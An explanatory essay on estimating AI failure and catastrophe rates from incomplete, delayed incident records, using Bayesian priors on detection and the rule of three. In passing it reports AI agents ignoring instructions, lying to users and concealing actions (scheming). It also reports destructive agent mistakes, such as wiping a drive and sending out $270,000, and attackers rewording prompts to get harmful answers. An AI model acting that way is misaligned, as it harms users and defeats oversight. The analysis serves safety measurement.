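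| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Median delay | about 17 days (fitted) | 1 day (since 2021) |
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days (since 2021) |
| Months corrected | last 6 | last 4 |

For self-driving cars, the researchers fitted the reporting delays with a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are extremely long. The fitted curve implies that half of incidents are reported within 17 days but 18% take more than six months. The researchers corrected only the counts for the last six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. If the curve is right, the counts for older months are incomplete too.

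The correction also can't raise the count for a month with no recorded incidents, because zero divided by any share is still zero. In the self-driving data, 57% of months had no recorded incidents. An error in the delay model matters most in the latest month, and the researchers classified self-driving incidents as "rapidly expanding" based on that month, February 2025, which had a corrected count of four.

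For deepfakes, 97.7% of incidents since 2021 had a report within four months. The researchers multiplied the latest month's count by up to five, which prevented an artificial drop at the end of the series in September 2025. The correction made little difference to their main finding, a lasting rise starting in 2022, because it affected only four of the 43 months that the rise covers.

The AI Incident Database can be less up to date than its median delay of one day suggests. Its *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the publication of its first report, which leaves out the time until an editor adds the incident. If Abraham and colleagues used the same dates, their correction leaves out that later delay too. In early 2026, editors added several deepfake scams from Croatia that dated from 2023 and 2024. These scams were missing from the October 2025 data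 that Abraham and colleagues used, and were far too old for a four-month correction to account for.

Such late additions are common. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 in Atherton's list, 119 have a date:

| Date of incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 41 | 34% |
| January–April 2026 | 31 | 26% |
| 2025 | 37 | 31% |
| Before 2025 | 10 | 8% |

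Adding the 37 incidents from 2025 would raise the published total for 2025 from 362 to 399, and adding the four from 2024 would raise the 2024 total from 233 to 237. The increase between the two years would then be 68% instead of 55%. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the database's figures for past years may keep changing.

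A nowcast would struggle to predict these changes because they depend on what editors decide to research. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local news and found a cluster of older incidents. Editors can also fall behind. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the database's low intake in 2022 to limited data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

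### What a delay correction leaves out

A nowcast estimates how many failures will eventually enter the record. Failures that nobody ever reports have no delay to measure, so they do not appear in the triangle. The estimate of 1,260 for the assistant still leaves out 1,740 of its 3,000 failures.

Very long delays are also missing, because the data can't include a delay longer than the period they cover. Hackers broke into the hotel company Marriott's systems in 2014, but the public didn't learn of it until 2018. An analyst with three years of data would have seen no delay that long and might have assumed that none occur. For a model released six months ago, every known delay is under six months. The developer can use delays from an older product, but it has to assume that the new one's failures come to light equally quickly, and flaws in AI-written code could take years to appear.

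A model may also be replaced before its failures are known. OpenAI used four successive ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a Californian man's delusions before a suicide attempt in March 2025, when OpenAI had not yet introduced any of the four. If the developer files a late report under the month it arrived, it will attribute the failure to the wrong model. Filing the report under the date and model version of the conversation avoids this, but the corrected rate may come too late to affect the decision to keep the old model running. The developer can still use that rate to check the accuracy of its forecasts.

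### When to freeze a count

Before launch, the developer should decide how long to wait before comparing a month's count with its forecast, because someone who watches the count rise may be tempted to stop counting while it still looks good. A reasonable choice is the time by which at least 95% of cases had arrived in past months. For the assistant, that is two months after the month ends. Any remaining correction is then small compared with the uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity.

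The developer can compare months sooner if it counts each month's failures after the same amount of time. It had recorded 840 of March's failures by the end of March and 882 of April's by the end of April, a rise of 5%. This requires no model, only the assumption that reporting has not sped up or slowed down.

Late reports can only add to the count, unless reviewers later withdraw cases, so the developer can recognise a bad month earlier than a good one. Its forecast of 2 per 100,000 implies 840 confirmed failures once all reports are in. April's count has already passed that, although the excess is small enough to be due to chance. A count of 600 at the end of April would have been well below the forecast, but dividing it by 70% to correct for late reports gives 857. Abraham and colleagues similarly suggest that, in live monitoring, developers wait until a decline has lasted a set number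 of months before treating a risk as lower.

When most reports are still missing, it is better to publish a range than a single figure. If a month has four recorded incidents and the correction factor is five, the estimate is 20, but chance variation alone gives a 95% interval from about 5 to 51.

After freezing a count, the developer should keep the frozen figure with its date and continue to update a separate live count. If many more late cases arrive than predicted, the developer needs to estimate the delays again before correcting another month.

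Developers should act on individual cases without waiting for corrected counts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that responding to an emergency may require information within hours or minutes, while reports can take months to reach an incident database. If a user reports that the assistant recommended a lethal dose of a medicine, the developer should investigate that day, even though it won't have a reliable failure rate for the month until much later.

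## Updating a pre-release estimate with incomplete counts

The hypothetical assistant's developer forecast 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. It has since recorded 882 failures in 100 million conversations, which it believes is about 29% of the failures that occurred. Bayesian statistics can combine the forecast and the count to estimate the failure rate. The prior gives the probability of each possible failure rate before anyone looks at the count, and the posterior gives the probabilities afterwards.

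### When detection is known

Let *r* be the failure rate per 100,000 conversations, *N* the number of conversations in units of 100,000 (here *N* = 1,000), and *d* the probability that a failure is detected. The number of recorded failures, *C*, follows a Poisson distribution with mean *N* × *r* × *d*.

If *d* is known, the simplest prior for *r* is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, as in the gamma-Poisson shrinker. It has a mean of *a*/*b* and carries about as much information as *a* failures observed in *b* × 100,000 fully monitored conversations. The posterior is then another gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *C* and *b* + *N* × *d*, and its mean is

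(*a* + *C*) ÷ (*b* + *N* × *d*).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the prior mean is 2 and the 95% range is about 0.2 to 5.6. If the developer knows that *d* is exactly 0.294, the posterior mean is 884/295, or 3.0, with a range of 2.8 to 3.2. The forecast hardly affects the result because it counts as only 100,000 monitored conversations, while the record counts as 29.4 million.

If the developer assumes perfect detection, the same formula gives 884/1,001, or 0.88, with a range from 0.83 to 0.94. This range is almost the same as the ordinary error bar, and is also misleading.

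### When detection is uncertain

A real developer has to give *d* a prior too. The calculation is easiest on a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

ln(*C*/*N*) = ln *r* + ln *d* + counting error.

Suppose the developer's prior for the failure rate has a median of 2 and a 95% range of 0.4 to 10, a factor of 5 either way. Its prior for the detection rate has a median of 29.4% and a 95% range of 16% to 53%, a factor of 1.8 either way. Most of the uncertainty about detection comes from the closed logs. If conversations in those logs are up to five times as risky as the others, the logs that the developer can read may contain as few as 32% of all failures, instead of 70%.

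If both priors are normal distributions on the log scale, each one's variance is (ln *u*/1.96)², where *u* is its factor. That gives 0.674 for the forecast and 0.090 for detection. The variance from counting is about 1/882, or 0.001. The rest takes four steps:

1. Divide the recorded rate by the median detection probability. This gives 0.882/0.294, or 3.0 per 100,000, with a variance of 0.090 + 0.001 = 0.091.
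2. Weight the forecast and this estimate by one over their variances. The weights are 1.48 and 10.98, or 12% and 88% of the total.
3. Average the logarithms: 0.12 × ln 2 + 0.88 × ln 3 ≈ 1.05. Converting back gives a posterior median of about 2.9.
4. The posterior variance is 1/(1.48 + 10.98), or 0.080, which corresponds to a factor of 1.74.

The 95% range for the failure rate is therefore 1.6 to 5.0 per 100,000. It includes the forecast, but there is about a 90% chance that the true rate is higher than 2.

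The log-normal prior is a convenient approximation. It allows detection probabilities above 100%, although their total probability is negligible here. A beta distribution avoids this problem because it covers only values from 0 to 100%. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that combined a gamma prior for the rate with a beta prior for reporting, which keeps the posterior estimates tractable. More complicated models need simulation.

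### Why more data do not help

The counting error on 882 failures is about 3%, while detection is uncertain by a factor of 1.8. Uncertainty about detection accounts for almost 99% of the variance in step 1, so a longer record would barely narrow the range.

| Conversations | Recorded failures | Uncertainty about detection | Posterior median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 88 | factor of 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6–5.1 |
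| 100 million | 882 | factor of 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.6–5.0 |
| 1 billion | 8,820 | factor of 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.6–5.0 |
| 100 million | 882 | factor of 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.5–3.6 |

Collecting a hundred times as much data barely narrows the range, but knowing the detection rate to within a factor of 1.2 narrows it enough to exclude the forecast.

As with Brazil's tuberculosis register, the count determines only the product of the failure rate and the detection probability. Bradshaw and Blei (2024) show in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* that, as the data grow without limit, the posterior for the product shrinks to a single point, but the posteriors for the rate and the reporting probability keep a fixed width and need not be centred on the true values. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general result that, once the product is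 fixed, the data do not change the prior probabilities of the different ways to divide it into a rate and a detection probability.

For the assistant, the prior medians are a failure rate of 2 per 100,000 and a detection probability of 0.294, which together give an expected recorded rate of 0.59 per 100,000. The actual recorded rate is 0.88, about 50% higher. In the calculation, a higher failure rate accounts for 88% of this excess (on the log scale) and better detection for 12%, only because the failure rate forecast was less certain than the detection estimate. The detection estimate rises from 29% to 31%.

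Vague priors don't avoid the problem. Bradshaw and Blei cite earlier work in which a uniform prior on the reporting probability and a standard uninformative prior on the rate produced an infinite average for the rate. This happens because a uniform prior gives substantial weight to tiny detection probabilities. If the assistant's developer detected one failure in 10,000, the 882 recorded failures would imply about 8.8 million in total.

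The data are more informative about changes in the rate. In Bradshaw and Blei's simulations, extra observations improved estimates of how the rate varied with another factor more than they improved estimates of its overall level.

### Information that separates rate from detection

Most sources of the missing outside information measure only one stage of detection.

| Source | What it measures | Result for the assistant |
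|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | Sensitivity of the grader and reviewers | They catch 60 of 100, so 50%–69% |
| Overlap with an independent monitor | The same | They catch 126 of its 210 failures, so 53%–67% |
| Audit of random unflagged conversations | The same, without relying on known failures | Very wide unless the sample is enormous |
| Earlier months' reporting delays | Share recorded by month's end | 55%–75% |
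| Audit of some closed logs | Share of failures in readable logs | Not yet done |

The developer would learn most from auditing closed business logs. If the grader's sensitivity is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, measuring it perfectly would reduce the overall uncertainty about detection only from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.75. Even a fairly small audit could reduce it much more.

Stoner and colleagues corrected Brazil's tuberculosis counts using the World Health Organization's detection estimates, which had confidence intervals such as 78% to 100% for 2012. Converting these estimates into a prior gave a 95% range of roughly 77% to 94% for the average detection rate. Their simulations suggested that such a narrow prior would produce misleading intervals if its centre was even moderately wrong, so they widened it to about 70% to 96%. In other simulations, including some places whose counts were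 known to be complete reduced prediction error more than using a more confident prior. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to have experts check every conversation in some part of its traffic.

A factor that affects detection but not the number of failures can also help separate the two. For example, a developer could run a stricter grader on randomly chosen days and see how much the confirmed count rises. Without deliberate experiments like this, the information is often weak. In a simulation with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with the factor that drove it, however strong the true effect was.

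Repeated reports of the same event are another source, as in the method that Liu and colleagues applied to reports to city authorities.

### How far to trust the forecast

The width of the prior on the failure rate should be based on the errors in earlier forecasts. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues list forecasts and recorded rates for 20 kinds of failure. Nineteen forecasts were within a factor of 4 of the recorded rate, and the one for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The typical size of all 20 errors corresponds to a 95% range of a factor of about 5.5, or about 3 without calculator hacking. The researchers have fixed the software difference they suspect caused many of the largest errors, so a future range might reasonably be narrower than 5.5. But leaving out the worst error would be risky until later forecasts show that it was exceptional.

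The forecasts also tended to be too low. All nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, and the recorded rates were about 1.5 times the forecasts in geometric mean. A developer with this history might raise its prior median from 2 to 3 as well as widen the range. Twenty forecasts for one release are not independent tests, however, because a single fault in the simulation could affect many of them. The errors also leave out failures that the grader missed both before and after release, and the prior on detection should account for uncertainty about those.

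Overconfidence in the forecast can hide a real problem. If the assistant's developer trusted its forecast to within a factor of 1.5 instead of 5, the posterior median would be 2.3, with a range from 1.6 to 3.2. The developer would then attribute about two thirds of the excess failures to unexpectedly good detection.

Researchers who reuse results from earlier drug trials have to decide how much weight to give them. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) advises them to consider how recent the old data are, whether the patients were similar, and whether the way the outcome is measured has changed. It also asks them to fix the prior in advance and recommends comparing the result with one from a prior that contains little information. An AI developer can ask the same questions about conversations with an older model that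 were labelled by an older grader.

One way to discount old data is to use a power prior, which raises the likelihood of that data to a power α (*Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, 2022). With a gamma prior, this multiplies both the old failures and the old conversations by α. Suppose the assistant's forecast came from 20 failures in a million simulated conversations. At full weight, the 95% range is 1.2 to 3.0 failures per 100,000 conversations. With α = 0.1, the evidence counts as 2 failures in 100,000 conversations, and the range widens to 0.2 to 5.6. The average stays at 2, so discounting does not correct a forecast that is consistently too low.

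The developer has to choose α or estimate it from how well the old and new data agree. The same paper shows that estimating α can discard the old data completely but can never give them full weight, even when the two datasets agree and are both very large.

**When the forecast contradicts the count.** Before looking at the record, the developer can use its priors to calculate a plausible range of counts. For the assistant, the 95% range is about 106 to 3,270 recorded failures, so 882 is unremarkable. A count of 12,348 would fall far outside that range. It would imply a rate of 42 per 100,000, which is 21 times the forecast, the same ratio as in OpenAI's worst error. Better detection could explain only a small part of this, since the rate would be 12.3 per 100,000 even if the developer had detected every failure.

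The log-scale calculation handles this case badly because it still gives the forecast a weight of 12%, which pulls the estimate from 42 down to 29, and leaves the range as narrow as before. A robust mixture prior works better. *From priors to performance* (2026), a review of ways to reuse old data, describes a version that gives weight γ to an informative prior and 1 − γ to a vague one. Suppose the developer gives 80% to its forecast and 20% to a vague prior with the same median and a 95% range of a factor of 100. With 12,348 recorded failures, the weight on the forecast falls to about 5% and the estimate is 39. With 882, the weight rises to about 91% and the estimate is still 2.9.

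*Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) compares such a mixture with a fixed power prior for using results from one disease to choose doses for another. The two methods performed about equally well when the diseases responded alike. The paper recommends the mixture because, unlike the fixed power prior, it limits the harm from misleading old data no matter how much they conflict with the new data.

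### Explaining a gap between forecast and count

When a count is far from its forecast, a developer should rule out changes in measurement before concluding that the assistant behaves differently than expected. The checks below begin with those that usually take the least work.

1. **Definition.** Check that the forecast and the count cover the same failures in the same unit. A forecast made with the grader may cover only failures that the grader can catch. If the assistant's forecast of 2 was of this kind, the developer should correct the count for closed logs and late entries but not for the grader's misses. The comparable rate would be 882/(0.7 × 0.7), or 1,800 failures in 100 million conversations. That is 1.8 per 100,000, slightly better than forecast.
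2. **Exposure.** Check whether the number of conversations or the mix of subjects has changed.
3. **Grader version.** Run the old and new graders on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's older tests because the graders had changed since the company first published them.
4. **Delay.** Compare months after the same waiting time, and check whether reviewers have worked faster or slower than usual.
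5. **Publicity and reporting rules.** Check for news stories, lawsuits, new laws or a redesigned reporting form.
6. **The assistant.** If a gap remains, compare it with the normal variation during the life of one model, then look for updates to the model, its instructions or its other safeguards.

Together, these causes can make a safer assistant look more dangerous. For example, if an update cuts the assistant's failures by 20% in the same month that the developer installs a better grader and hires more reviewers, the developer may count more failures than before.

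| | First month | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occur | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| In readable logs | 2,100 (70%) | 1,680 (70%) |
| Flagged and confirmed | 1,260 (60%) | 1,428 (85%) |
| Recorded by month's end | 882 (70%) | 1,285 (90%) |

The recorded count rises by 46%. If the developer still assumes a detection probability of 29.4%, it will estimate 4.4 failures per 100,000 conversations and may withdraw a successful update. Using the new detection probability of 53.6% gives the correct rate of 2.4. Running the old grader on the second month's logs would also reveal the improvement, because it would yield 1,008 confirmed failures, down from 1,260 in the first month.

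Similarly, the increase in AI-related reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, may overstate how much more often people used AI for abuse. According to Stanford CIS, NCMEC received 67,000 such reports in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of more than 1.5 million for 2025, over 20 times as many, but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on.

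Amazon had been scanning training data for copies of known abuse images. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a spokesperson said that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company adds that it deliberately uses an "over-inclusive threshold", which produces a high percentage of false positives. The first and third checks would have caught these problems, because the count included a different kind of event and depended on how one company had set its detector. Without Amazon's reports, the total still rose about sixfold. Some of that rise may be real, but more than 133,000 of the remaining reports lacked the information needed to determine how anyone had used AI.

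NCMEC's figures also illustrate the fifth check. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to a new law that expanded what platforms had to report, and considers the new figure more realistic.

Sometimes no check can show why a count changed, and researchers have to use a statistical model to divide the change between its possible causes. The number of sexual assaults that students reported to US colleges rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while student numbers barely changed. Bradshaw and Blei used a national crime survey to set priors on both the assault rate and the share of assaults that students report. They estimated that the reported share rose from 17.3% to 24.2%, while the assault rate stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 students. They concluded that better reporting is a more likely explanation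 than an increase in assaults.

Their priors favoured this conclusion because they let a school's reporting rate vary from year to year several times as much as its assault rate. This assumption may well be realistic, but the reported counts alone could not confirm it.

The same study shows why a rise in reports means less where detection is poor. Randolph College had 4 reported assaults in 2019 and an estimated reporting rate of 53%, while the University of South Carolina's main campus had 5 reported assaults and an estimated rate of 14%. If the number of assaults stayed the same, changes in reporting alone would have a 13% chance of raising the next count at Randolph and a 42% chance at South Carolina.

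### Do the priors decide the answer?

The objection that a developer can get a reassuring result by choosing suitable priors is partly right. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a general version, in which the data determine only a region of possible values and the prior determines the probabilities within that region. More data would eventually correct a misleading prior on a quantity that the count measures directly, but not a misleading prior on detection.

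The best reply is to publish the result under a range of assumptions about detection. In the table, the median detection probability varies, while the forecast's prior and the factor of 1.8 stay the same.

| Median detection probability | Posterior median per 100,000 | 95% range | Chance that the rate is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.3–7.0 | 99% |
| 29.4% | 2.9 | 1.6–5.0 | 90% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.2–3.8 | 62% |
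| 50% | 1.8 | 1.0–3.1 | 35% |

Readers who distrust the developer's detection rate can use another row. They can also see that the disagreement is about that rate, since anyone who believes the assistant failed less often than forecast has to argue that the developer catches more than about 44% of failures.

The prior on the failure rate matters much less here than the detection estimate. Changing the prior's median from 1 to 4 raises the posterior median only from 2.6 to 3.1. The developer should therefore spend more effort justifying its detection estimate than its prior, and write down both before seeing the count.

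The observed count also gives a range for the failure rate that does not depend on the forecast. If between 16% and 53% of failures are detected, the rate is between about 1.7 and 5.4 per 100,000, apart from a small counting error. The width of this range comes entirely from the limits on the detection rate, so a critic of the range has to dispute those limits.

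## What few or no recorded failures say about catastrophes

The developer can estimate a failure rate from the hypothetical assistant's 882 recorded failures if it knows the probability of detecting a failure. It may have no records of the worst outcomes, such as a conversation that leads to someone's death. An empty record still limits how common such outcomes can be, but the limit is weaker than it looks.

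### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per conversation. The number recorded in *N* conversations then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *N* × *r* × *d*, where *d* is the detection probability, and the chance of recording none is *e*^(−*Nrd*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*e*^(−*Nrd*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ (*N* × *d*) ≈ 3 ÷ (*N* × *d*).

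Statisticians call this the rule of three. With perfect detection, no recorded catastrophes in 100 million conversations would give a bound of 3 in 100 million. If the developer detects catastrophes no better than ordinary failures, *d* is 0.294 and the bound is about 1 in 10 million. At that rate, about ten catastrophes would occur in an average month, and the developer would have a 5% chance of recording none.

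Waiting two months for late reports raises the detection probability to 42% and lowers the bound to 1 in 14 million. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the developer has recorded one catastrophe and 6.3 if it has recorded two.

The bound is also weaker if a search needs several examples to detect a problem. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Under the rule of three, finding none would give a bound of 0.43 per 100,000. But they relied on the search only for kinds of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so each could have only a 0.5% chance of being missed. These two conditions replace the 3 in the rule with about 20, so their threshold was 2.86 per 100,000.

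A failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about every 10 months at the assistant's level of use, and the developer would record one about every 34 months. In the first year, there is a 70% chance that at least one occurs and a 70% chance that the developer records none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need to record no such failures for eight and a half years. If the true rate were one in a billion, about ten catastrophes would occur in that time.

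### Are severe failures easier to detect?

The detection probability of 29.4% comes from ordinary failures. A death is more likely to prompt an investigation than a wrong recipe, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news coverage to favour such harms. A mass poisoning could hardly go unnoticed, but investigators might never learn that the poisoner had consulted an AI system. A dangerous flaw in AI-written code could cause no harm for years, and an AI agent might conceal what it did.

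| Kind of catastrophe | Assumed detection probability | Upper bound after an empty month | Expected per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious and quickly traced to the assistant | 100% | 1 in 33 million | 3 |
| As hard to detect as ordinary failures | 29.4% | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Usually blamed on something else | 5% | 1 in 1.7 million | 60 |
| Concealed | 1% | 1 in 330,000 | 300 |

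The developer should give separate bounds for obvious and concealed catastrophes, because it can't tell from an empty record what share is concealed. If half were concealed, the average detection probability would be 50.5% and the overall bound 1 in 17 million. If nearly all were concealed, the overall bound would be close to 1 in 330,000.

There is little evidence on which row is most realistic. In drug safety, most of the hospital studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed found that serious side effects went unreported about as often as less serious ones. The more severe harms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were difficult to attribute to scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. The most severe was a murder-suicide that a lawsuit links to an OpenAI chatbot. Even if the chatbot validated the user's paranoid beliefs, as the lawsuit alleges, it may not have been pursuing a goal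 of its own. An analyst counting catastrophes caused by scheming could know about the deaths and still not know whether to include them.

### What failure-free operation can support

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

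They calculate what an observer with no prior beliefs about a system could conclude from watching it run without failure for a time *t*₀. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

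Imperfect detection makes this worse, because the assistant's 100 million conversations provide only as much evidence as 29.4 million fully monitored ones. After a month with no recorded catastrophes, the chance that the next month's record is also empty is 50%, but the chance that no catastrophe occurs in that month is only 29.4 ÷ (29.4 + 100), or 23%.

A developer usually has other reasons to think catastrophes are rare, and these can justify a much more optimistic prior. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure essentially has to believe this before the test.

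A developer's earlier successes are limited evidence that its next model will meet its safety target. If an observer starts with no opinion of a development method, and all *n* products made by it have met their safety target, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successful models, the fifth still has a one in six chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this calculation is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

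Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that every claim should come with a stated level of confidence. They also note that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, doubts about whether the test would recognise a failure become more important, as they do with AI graders.

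### Assuming the worst about the prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to limit the influence of an optimistic prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as an 80% chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least reassuring result.

This caution can greatly increase the evidence needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without failure are enough to support the claim. If the assessor keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, the requirement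 rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 tasks.

A long record without failures can reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for a small chance that test results depend on one another. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the rest, so a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses has almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. As successes accumulate, a conservative estimate of confidence in the system rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes is suspicious because the tests may be too easy or failures may be going undetected.

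The fall to zero depends on a prior that rules out a perfect system. Salako and Zhao expect much better agreement with ordinary methods when the software may have no faults. But doubts about detection still limit what a clean record can show. Suppose the assistant's developer gives a 20% chance to a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10 million and an 80% chance to no risk. It also allows a 5% chance that its monitoring can't detect this kind of catastrophe. After a year with no recorded catastrophes, the probability of the 1 in 10 million rate falls to 1.2%. It stays there however long the record remains empty, because the only remaining danger is a catastrophe the monitoring can't detect. To reduce the probability further, the developer has to test the monitoring.

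### Why past use may not represent future danger

The rule of three applies to the conversations that produced the record. Extending it to later conversations requires assuming that the risk has not risen.

**Models and users change.** If the developer replaces the assistant's model every three months and restarts the count each time, the bound can never fall below about 1 in 29 million. Carrying over the old record would help only if the new model were no more dangerous than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make a system.

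*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth in a simpler case. A self-driving car has driven safely in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the conservative confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would, and further winter driving adds little. The car's software stays the same in this example, so a developer would need a separate argument to reuse evidence from an older AI model.

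**Many failures can share one cause.** A hundred million conversations with one model are not that many independent tests if the main danger is a faulty update or, as in the attack on Hugging Face, agents acting together. If the developer has made 12 updates and none was catastrophic, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an update is catastrophic is about 22%, no matter how many people used each one.

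Attackers, unlike ordinary users, search systematically for requests that a model should refuse but will answer, and they can share what they find. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can make a harmful answer far more likely. A clean record from before anyone found the effective wording would therefore be a poor guide to the risk afterwards.

Looking only at products still in use can hide the risk of a catastrophe. Imagine 1,000 AI products, each with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would force its withdrawal within a year. After a year, about 900 would still be running, all with clean records, and someone who examined only those would see no sign of the risk. An analyst can avoid this mistake by counting every product from its launch, unless the catastrophe would leave nobody to examine the records.

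### Lesser failures and near misses

Lesser failures are common enough to count, so it is tempting to use them to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The assumed link is

catastrophe rate = rate of lesser failures × chance that a lesser failure becomes a catastrophe.

The assistant has 3 lesser failures per 100,000 conversations. Suppose the developer follows up a random 1,000 of these failures and finds that none led to a death. By the rule of three, the chance that such a failure leads to a death is below 3 in 1,000, so the rate of deaths is below about 1 in 11 million conversations. This is almost the same bound as from a month with no recorded deaths, but it doesn't require the developer to detect deaths across all 100 million conversations. However, this bound covers only deaths that begin with a failure the developer already knows how to find.

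Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the argument less formally. They found no catastrophic scheming, but they regard behaviour such as ignoring instructions and lying to users as a possible precursor to it. They compare tracking this behaviour to reporting near misses in aviation, which can reveal a systemic problem before a crash.

The strongest reason to accept the comparison is that the same mistake can be trivial or disastrous depending on what an agent can access. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and the agent deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. In another, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to someone who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Similar mistakes by agents with access to a hospital's records or a power grid could be far worse.

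This is also a reason to doubt any fixed multiplier. If lesser failures became half as common but wider access made each one ten times as likely to end in catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would rise fivefold, while an analyst who tracked only the lesser failures would see an improvement.

Catastrophes may also have different causes from the recorded failures. Most of the harms in the study could have come from misunderstood instructions, whereas a catastrophe might require an agent that plans and conceals its actions, or a skilled attacker. Training a model to understand instructions better would reduce misunderstandings but might do nothing about the other causes.

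The study's scores show how easily such an extrapolation could go wrong. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 out of 9, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. From 5 to 7, the count fell by a factor of about 3 to 5 with each point, so an analyst might have expected six or more incidents at 8 instead of one. The scores are also unsuitable for this purpose because they mainly measure the strength of the evidence that scheming occurred, so a well-documented minor incident can outscore a poorly documented serious one.

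Testing the link would require data of several kinds:

- a severity score that does not depend on how good the evidence is, with reasonable agreement between reviewers;
- the number of tasks in which each failure could have occurred, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot provide;
- a record of what each agent had access to, and of what stopped each near miss from becoming worse;
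- follow-up of a random sample of lesser failures, including those that seemed harmless.

For each cause of failure, analysts could use the number of minor failures to predict how many moderate ones will occur in the next six months, then check the prediction. If it was accurate, they could use moderate failures to predict severe ones. Accurate predictions at every observed level of severity would make an extrapolation to catastrophes more credible, but would not test it directly.

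The records would also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that merging them can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. For example, a car's safety monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and both are errors, but their consequences differ greatly.

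### Wording a claim based on a clean record

"No known catastrophes" is almost meaningless without the amount of use and the chance of detection. A developer could instead write:

> In April, version 3 of the assistant had 100 million conversations, and we recorded no deaths caused by its advice. If we detect at least 16% of such deaths, and they occur independently at a constant rate, fewer than 1 in 5 million conversations led to one (95% confidence). We have measured how often we detect ordinary failures, but we have not tested how often we detect deaths. This estimate does not cover later versions, new tools or deliberate attacks.

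The 16% figure is the lower end of the developer's range for ordinary failures. A regulator could ask for the same calculation at 5% and 1%, and for evidence that simulated cases of the catastrophe reach the final record.

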